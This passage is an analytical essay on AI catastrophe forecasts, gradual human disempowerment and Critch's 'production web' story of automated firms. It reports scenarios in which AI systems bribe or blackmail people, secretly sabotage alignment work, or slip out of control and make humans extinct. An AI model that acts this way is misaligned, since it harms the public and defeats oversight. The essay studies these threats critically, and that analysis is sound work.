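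Short-term events could hardly have closed the gap, because the sceptics started so low. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent. The two groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to think that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Blake argued that the world is too complicated for events to follow the theorists' story. Wesley, a concerned participant, asked why almost all unpredicted outcomes should be good. This question is a fair challenge to an estimate of one in a thousand, but unpredictability does not justify an estimate of one in five either.

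### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over a much longer period. The question covered six outcomes:

- People deliberately use AI to cause human extinction.
- AI intentionally causes human extinction.
- AI causes human extinction by accident or as a side effect.
- AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction.
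- Typical human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm.
- Typical human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI's effects without human direction.

Well-being here means how people in the median country rate their own lives. That country was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7.

| When at least one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
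|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40 percent chance of at least one of these outcomes for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40 percent rather than 30 because they are medians of separate answers.

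The gap between the groups' forecasts narrows mostly when more kinds of harm are counted, and less when the period is extended. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the six outcomes, it is less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over the thousand years. The figures therefore only partly support the view that the groups mostly agree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe and disagree about when.

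The groups were also worried about different harms. The sceptics' median forecasts for each outcome before 2100 were 6.5 percent for very low well-being, 1 percent for the loss of half the population, and less than 0.1 percent for extinction. The concerned group's medians were 3 percent for very low well-being, 5 percent for the loss of half the population, and 15.5 percent for extinction. The sceptics put the chance that people would use AI to make life miserable at 4 percent, while the concerned group put it at 2 percent.

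80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* accurately reports that even the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. But this doesn't show that they expected the same danger as the concerned group, who gave 20 percent, only later. The survey had no separate question about extinction after 2100, so the sceptics may have expected it after that date or thought it would almost certainly never happen.

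### Why the sceptics expected slower change

Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90 percent chance and the median concerned participant 88 percent. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

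Some of that 405-year difference may come from the wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed AI advisers that really served their interests, or if they slowly turned themselves into AIs. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

Several of the sceptics' reasons would postpone the danger without removing it. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought AI would need physical skills to gain power over physical resources, and that these skills would take longer to develop than cognitive ones. AI might also run short of useful training data, and companies might take a long time to adopt AI.

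The sceptics' other reasons would make catastrophe less likely at any date. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for reasons such as cost or a collective decision. The median concerned forecaster gave 4 percent. Sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea, and another mentioned the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. A sceptic called James compared society to an immune system that would react to each harm before AI could do something worse.

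Concerned participants objected to James's comparison, which is close to the argument from speed of onset. One of them, Riley, said that regulation usually comes years after the first problems and called the government response to climate change "pretty bad". Others argued that AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it without waiting for better robots, and that human-level AI would speed up the research needed to surpass it.

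James thought AI could still become dangerous after 2100. He said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time for a superintelligence to be built, become misaligned and kill everyone. Blake added that a hostile AI that could live indefinitely might have no reason to hurry, and could sterilise humanity gradually.

### Does "later" mean "less likely"?

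A later danger gives people more time to prepare and correct mistakes. But if the danger continues, a longer period also gives it more chances to happen. With a constant annual risk *p*, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays at 0.05 percent, the total risk is about 4 percent over 75 years and about 39 percent over 1,000 years. A forecaster could therefore sincerely call the risk this century small and still expect a large risk over the millennium.

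Correction changes the result if it makes each year safer than the last. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.05 percent but halves every fifty years as people learn to control AI. The total risk is then about 2.3 percent over 75 years and never exceeds about 3.6 percent, however long humanity lasts. So extra time keeps the total low only if people use it to reduce the annual risk.

The groups' forecasts roughly indicate whether they expected that to happen. The next table converts their medians for the six outcomes into a constant annual risk within each period, assuming that none of the outcomes has already occurred.

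| Period | Concerned, risk per year | Sceptics, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 0.002% | 0.035% |

The concerned group appears to expect one very dangerous century, followed by near safety for any survivors. The annual risk that the sceptics forecast rises slightly after 2100 and eventually falls to about a third of its present level. These figures are approximate and based on the medians of eleven people in each group, and Rosenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. But the figures do not support the idea that the sceptics were relaxed about AI because they thought a century of delay would solve the problem.

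### The forecasters' record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The first three rows of the table cover scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

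| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists made larger mistakes on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change.

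That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly is therefore good in general, but it worked badly for AI, which weakens their case for a long delay. The poor result on AI does not show that 0.12 percent was too low, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The results also cover everyone in the tournament, so they do not show how well the eleven sceptics did.

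In April and May 2026, a different panel gave the Forecasting Research Institute new forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term meant AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

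The superforecasters on this panel also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Over nine months, they had raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They no longer expected slower progress than the experts did, at least in AI's capabilities.

The sceptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI very likely this century, so an AGI date of 2047 is consistent with their view. But if AGI arrives in 2047, their median date of 2450 would require humans to remain the main force in the world for another four centuries, alongside machines that could do most non-physical work better than humans can.

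## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of the power to respond

The least worried forecasters expected people to remain the main force in the world for centuries after machines had surpassed them at most work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose that position simply because nobody needed their work any more. No AI system in their scenario has to seize power or deceive anyone. Companies, governments and individuals make many small choices that benefit them at the time, which add up to a harm that nobody intended. In that respect, the scenario resembles climate change more than most AI scenarios do.

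### Bostrom's slow catastrophes

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops much further. In a shriek, it develops into something very narrow and undesirable. In a whimper, the slow class, an advanced civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until almost everything people value has gone.

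Bostrom's main example is evolutionary. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change them far faster than biological evolution changes people. Some agents, which he calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that bring no competitive advantage, such as play. They would fall behind agents that spent everything on growth.

The hobbyists' fate would depend on how well the law protected their property. If protection were almost perfect, they would keep what they had while their share of total wealth shrank. Otherwise, more efficient competitors would take their resources and they would die out. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then grow more slowly than a society that did not. Bostrom concluded that protection might require a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.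 He offered this as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

Bostrom drew a conclusion from slowness that is almost the opposite of the onset-speed argument's. A whimper might take a very long time, but it could be impossible to halt once the competition had begun, so the only feasible way to avoid the outcome might be to keep the process from starting. People would then lose the chance to respond near the beginning, perhaps centuries before the worst harm.

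### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
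3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, possibly even to keep themselves alive.

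The implicit influence in claim 2 is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed farmers, clerks and soldiers, and have eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. Much of people's explicit influence also depends on others needing them. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money, which most of them earn by working.

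Voting fits claim 3 less well, because a law giving every adult a vote could remain in force even if nobody worked. To show that votes would stop mattering, Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why officials would stop obeying election results, or why voters would stop understanding what they were voting on.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how the process might look from the inside. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, who then adopt them too. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. Later, a company's board overrules its AI on strategy, and the share price collapses because the AI's plan was better. The early adopters do well, and by the time anyone wants to change course, they have much to lose by doing so.

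### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer earns a living too.

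Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI could eventually take over that judgement as well, leaving people without more complex work to move into. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that insist on careful human oversight may therefore lose to firms that do not. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon, which would increase dependence on AI before it could fully do the work.

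Kulveit and colleagues chart one possible future, based on simulations by other economists, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in the early years would have good reason to think the pessimists were wrong.

### Culture

Ideas, customs and beliefs have always needed people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits how harmful a culture can become, since a community that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to lose out to its neighbours. If AI systems could create, spread and consume culture themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for every human who believed it. People have slowly learned to distrust spam, but faster cultural change would also give them less time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation.

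Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the articles became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without a human audience.

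### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for an educated workforce helped turn autocracies into democracies within about two generations. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a population that has lost all other power can revolt. A government that taxed AI companies, watched its citizens with AI and used autonomous weapons would be much less exposed to these pressures.

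Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with those of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has kept its elections and its wealth. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would become destitute. Norway's case also supports the proposal's main point about timing, that governments should tax AI while they still have reasons to care what citizens think.

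### How each weakens the others

People usually expect these systems to restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have commercial reasons to oppose some regulation, and if their share of the economy grew, they could spend more on persuading politicians and the public to let it grow further.

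Attempts to protect people can also create new weaknesses. If a government regulates culture to shield people from manipulative AI, it gains power over what they read and hear. If voters then get more direct control over the government to prevent abuse of that power, anyone who can manipulate voters also gains more control over the government.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how small groups might use AI to seize power, asked why feedback between the economy, culture and the state would not work in people's favour. He pointed out that all three start out fairly well aligned, so each might keep the others that way. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that the incentive to replace people with AI would act on all three at once. Replacing them would help a company against its competitors and a government against its rivals, and it would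 give many individuals cheaper and more patient companionship. This makes a drift in one direction plausible, but it does not show that the incentive would be stronger than the resistance.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or become richer but control an ever smaller share of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom drew a similar distinction with his hobbyists.

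Relative disempowerment could feel like success. In an invented example, people's income grows by 5 percent a year, while resources under AI control start at 1 percent of the economy and grow by 20 percent a year. After fifty years, people are more than eleven times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 99 percent to 11 percent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mixture of gain and powerlessness among Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce and share more work than ever, in countries where their communities have little power.

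Absolute disempowerment requires something further to go wrong. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop producing food and other resource-intensive goods for customers with little money. Housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment remained cheap.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that extinction could plausibly follow, because the loss of influence would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes substantial resources. But survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing, and a few million people could live on much less land than it takes to feed eight billion. For everyone to die, people would have to lose access to nearly all usable land, including the plots of subsistence farmers who buy little from anyone, and there would have to be no government both willing and able to prevent it.

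Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that a claim of extinction needs its own argument, one that shows why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere people live. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could become poor and powerless, but they do not make that argument.

A permanent loss of human influence could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding condition for that too, requiring that people have no realistic way of regaining their influence. Handing decisions to AI systems does not meet this condition if people can still replace the systems and reverse the arrangement.

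Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone now regrets it. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions could look like a utopia, with kind and competent AI systems in charge of a happy population. But the descendants of aristocrats kept the vote and could take up the new professions. People who had lost their influence to AI might have no comparable place in the society that followed, and they would depend on its goodwill.

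### Ownership, taxes and votes

Davidson accepts that people's wages would disappear, but he does not think all humans would lose economic power. If AI systems are property and earn nothing, everything they produce belongs to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep making copies until those wages fell to roughly the cost of running a copy. If AI wages somehow stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson does expect wealth to become extremely concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

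Whether people benefit from AI-driven growth depends heavily on whether AI systems can own things. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) first assumes that companies owned by people receive the income from AI. In a second case, where the AI captures that income, growth still accelerates but people no longer benefit. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, one of its authors predicted that the first assumption to fail would be that AI has no rights.

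*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a legal form called an A-corp and acknowledges that A-corps might accumulate enough resources for AI to control much of the economy. It replies that people could still vote, regulate AI, and tax it to support those who lost their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI may not value leisure and so would have no reason to work less.

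Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would preserve people's power, even if they began with all of it. When the industrial revolution began, landowning aristocrats held most of the wealth and controlled the political system, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The best returns came from factories and railways, often built by newcomers. Investors could not buy a share of every promising new business then, and they cannot easily do so now.

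If independent AI agents keep even a little of the value they create, their share can compound. If 1 percent of the original owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners have only 37 percent left after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks the figure in today's economy is closer to half, which would leave the original owners with less than 1 percent after seven rounds.

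Davidson would reply that people could have AI systems invest for them, so they wouldn't have to repeat the aristocrats' mistakes. This is a good reply if the systems are honest and everyone has access to the same investments. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf in 2025 pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Others noted that these legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much, so the likely winners would be the few people with access. On this point the evidence favours Davidson's prediction of extreme inequality over the prediction that everyone would lose power.

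Millidge also argues that owners could lose practical control before they lost their wealth. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones. A person might own a large part of the economy on paper but have little idea what it was doing.

Kulveit and colleagues reply more generally that taxes and property rights both depend on the state, so relying on them shifts the burden of protecting people onto it. A government that taxes its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead distributed money from AI companies, it would not need the recipients, while they would depend on it completely, so economic influence would shift from the people to the state.

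Davidson objected that property rights already depend entirely on the state. The answer was that a worker who loses their savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. To reduce this dependence, Davidson also suggested that the government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not rely on a new political decision each year. This would make it harder to neglect people by accident, though a government could still choose to confiscate the investments.

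International competition makes the taxes less secure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful countries might be those whose citizens had the least influence. Bostrom had the same worry about societies that supported their hobbyists.

### Could aligned AI solve the problem?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. Davidson thinks this gives too little weight to what obedient AI could do. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn political leaders and company executives that they were about to lose their power. In the countries and companies that led in AI, perhaps only dozens of people would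 need to agree on a solution, and they would have years of repeated dealings to build trust.

Kulveit replied that large institutions do not really have dozens of people in control. A person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than it serves them, so an AI loyal to a government department might serve the department rather than its minister or the public. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The agency still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say.

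Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and subsequent kings gave up their remaining powers under the threat of similar treatment. The closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover. The historical correction is fair, but Kulveit is still right on the narrower point that a formal title can last for centuries after the power has gone.

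One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept an arrangement that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to an AI. Each person who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, which would pressure others to accept too. Even people who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

Like Shulman, Davidson doubts that AI would remain only slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could work on alignment for years while disempowerment was under way. If they secretly sabotaged that work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

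Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, including the belief that AI deserves to inherit the world. Eventually more than 99 percent of what AI produces serves ends people would not value. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still guessed that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

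His guess seems reasonable for scenarios in which literally everyone loses power. Truthful AI would give the people who controlled it a strong defence, if they chose to listen to it. Ordinary citizens would be much less secure, because an AI that faithfully served a small elite could help it exclude everyone else.

### Why slowness might not help

Davidson explicitly makes the argument from speed of onset. He writes that an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, but that gradual disempowerment would let people study the problem as it developed and respond with the help of powerful AI. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He adds that if everyone faced absolute disempowerment, everyone would have an enormous incentive to prevent it.

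Incentives help only people who can act on them, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that people would become less able to act as their incentive to do so grew. A two-line model with invented numbers illustrates why this matters.

Let *h* be the share of important decisions that people can steer, starting at 1. Let *e* be the share that AI adoption erodes each year, and *r* the strength of people's response. If the response depends only on how much people have lost, the yearly change in *h* is:

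dh/dt = −e + r(1 − h)

If people also need their remaining influence in order to respond, it is:

dh/dt = −e + r·h(1 − h)

The extra *h* weakens the response as people lose control. When they can steer only a tenth of decisions, they respond a tenth as strongly as they would if losing control did not weaken their response. The table shows the results for *r* = 0.10.

| Yearly erosion | Response depends only on the loss | Response also needs remaining influence |
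|---|---|---|
| e = 0.02 | h settles at 0.80 | h settles at 0.72 |
| e = 0.03 | h settles at 0.70 | h falls from 1 to zero in about 103 years |

At the lower rate of erosion, the two assumptions give similar results. At the higher rate, one society loses 30 percent of its influence and the other loses everything. Because h(1 − h) is never larger than one quarter, the weakened society can regain at most 2.5 percentage points a year with *r* at 0.10, so it cannot stop the decline if it loses 3 points a year.

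The 103-year decline would also be misleading to live through. People's influence falls by 3 percentage points a year at first, but by only half a point a year when they have lost half of it. Their influence stays between 60 and 40 percent for about 38 years, so people in those decades could easily believe that the problem was nearly over. The decline then speeds up again. To stop it at the halfway point, they would need to raise *r* above 0.12. If they waited until they could steer only a tenth of decisions, they would need to raise *r* above 0.33.

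Slower erosion helps if the response stays equally strong, as the row for 0.02 shows. But if everything, including the response, happens at half the speed, the society still loses all its influence, in 206 years instead of 103. A long decline is therefore not reassuring by itself. Even at an erosion rate of 0.02, a war or other shock that pushed *h* below 0.28 would start a decline to zero.

The model combines presidents, shareholders and the unemployed in a single number, so it cannot distinguish between everyone losing power and a few people accumulating it. It treats every delegated decision as a loss, although people may be able to reverse some of them whenever they like. It also leaves out trustworthy AI, which could strengthen the response as people's influence fell. If that effect were large enough, the decline would stop and Davidson would be right.

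The rate of erosion is unlikely to stay constant either. AI development could stall, although *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as a common assumption of gradual scenarios. It could also speed up. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, partly because building infrastructure takes time. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, compares "gradual" to the "slow" in slow takeoff, since both are relative to the usual sudden scenario. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a few years.

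### The four questions for gradual disempowerment

Some of the harm would be visible early, but the early signs could look like good news. Wages might rise at first, the economy would grow, and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control in military systems until they had already given up their authority.

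Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI can own, taxes on AI income, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard the limits mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around the rules as the forbidden uses of AI become more valuable. Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy and support themselves without human control, and thinks companies have little direct economic reason to build them. His proposal would keep AI from becoming an independent owner, but governments could still stop needing their citizens.

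If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose the ability to act as the harm grew, because losing that ability is the harm. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that their remedies assume society can still recognise and correct its mistakes, and that this ability may already be weaker than they suppose. Millidge is more hopeful about politics. He expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, which would give them some time to use their political power to protect their economic power.

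Late action could work as long as people controlled the courts, the army and the tax system, though it would become more expensive as the economy came to depend on AI. Forty years into the process, a parliament could still forbid AI systems to own property, but it might by then rely on those systems for most of its revenue and for advice on whether the ban was wise.

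## Competition among automated companies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has described how automated companies could stop needing human customers. In his "production web" story, everyone eventually dies. The story is narrower than gradual disempowerment because it is almost entirely about the economy.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told the story in several versions. The first goes roughly like this:

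1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff without them.
2. Firms that automate their management make decisions and close deals faster. Firms that hold back lose business, so nearly every industry follows.
3. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another.
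4. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies that auditors cannot follow, and courts find no harm to consumers because prices are so low.
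6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories for basic needs and cannot overcome their defences.
7. The firms no longer have to please anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

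In step 4, the supply chain becomes circular. A mine can supply a steelworks, which supplies a robot factory, which supplies the mine. Today such a chain is profitable only if people eventually buy something it produces. In Critch's story, the firms can keep growing by selling to each other.

Critch then changes the details to show how little they matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group.

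He also told a fast version, in which automated trading organisations go from their first release to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. He asked readers not to concentrate on speed, because he thinks competition can produce the same outcome at either pace. But he conceded that a very fast war might be more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, which gives people more chances to propose peace. Extra time would seem to help regulators as well.

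In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, retold the story as an example of harm for which no single company is responsible. In their version, the quality of life improves in almost every country at first, and the turn from helpful to harmful is too gradual to provoke collective action. The ending is less certain than in the 2021 version. People have to decide when and how to shut the companies down. At best, they succeed and then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

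The last step is the least convincing. Burning all 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in Halstead's high estimate of recoverable fossil fuel would use up only about 1 percent of the oxygen in the air, so ordinary industry could not suffocate people within decades. A shortage of farmland is more plausible. In a later story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast.

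The earlier steps depend on companies nearly always making the most efficient change available. One reader of the 2021 post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Both would slow the process, but it isn't clear that either would stop it.

### Critch's estimate

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave humanity about a 15 percent chance of surviving the development of AI. He was 80 percent confident that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029, and he divided the danger into two parts.

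| Route to extinction | Probability | When most of the risk falls | Last deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Four-fifths of it before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| People keep control at first, then gradually cede it | A further 50% | Four-fifths of it from 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

The 50 percent is additional to the 35 percent. If AI escapes human control and then builds an economy that kills everyone, Critch counts that under the first route. His numbers leave a 65 percent chance of avoiding the first kind of extinction, and gradual extinction accounts for 50 of those 65 points. Someone who accepted his numbers and then learned that the first AGI systems were safely under control should therefore put the risk of gradual extinction at about 77 percent, rather than 50 percent.

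His main reason is an attitude he calls successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate this, for reasons such as short-term profit, dislike of humanity or love for an AI companion. These people would gain power as they helped to build what he calls the machine economy, the industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight. Industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, would wither. AI that obeyed its owners would not prevent this if enough of them did not mind.

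Critch's 50 percent figure has little support. He bases his view of successionism on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and concludes that more than 1 percent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He does not show how a minority of that size leads to a 50 percent chance of extinction. His estimates have also changed a lot. In 2021 he gave at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would race each other into extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. The categories do not match exactly, and AI advanced quickly in those three years, but changes that large suggest that the 50 percent is a strong personal impression. Davidson, who has thought about many of the same mechanisms, considers it much less likely than Critch does that all humans would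 lose power after people had solved alignment.

"Gradual" here means that if AGI arrived at the end of 2029, the last people would die about ten to twenty years later. Governments took longer than that to get from the first IPCC report to the Paris Agreement. The time to respond would be even shorter, because Critch expects the outcome to become unavoidable some years before the last deaths.

A commenter on the 2024 post was more hopeful about those years, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The difficulty would be agreeing that the danger was real and choosing a policy. AI could help with both, and by Critch's account people would have AGI for years before extinction. This is the argument from speed of onset, with AI also shortening the time people need to respond, and it works if people can trust what the AI tells them.

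### Would the owners notice?

In the comments on the 2021 post, Christiano objected that the companies in the story have shareholders, who want food and breathable air as well as dividends. If each company's AI were loyal to its shareholders, it would tell the board what was happening and put as much effort into securing food as into building factories. Christiano asked Critch to identify the decision at which a loyal AI manager would start to harm the people it worked for.

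Critch answered that the boards would give up their control voluntarily. At first the AI manager would consult its board regularly. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to act without them, even if it warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer a world in which all boards kept the meetings, but none could risk being the only one to keep them. They would need an agreement, and antitrust law is one obstacle to competitors making one. In Critch's account, each AI does what its board asked, and the failure occurs because the boards don't reach an agreement with each other.

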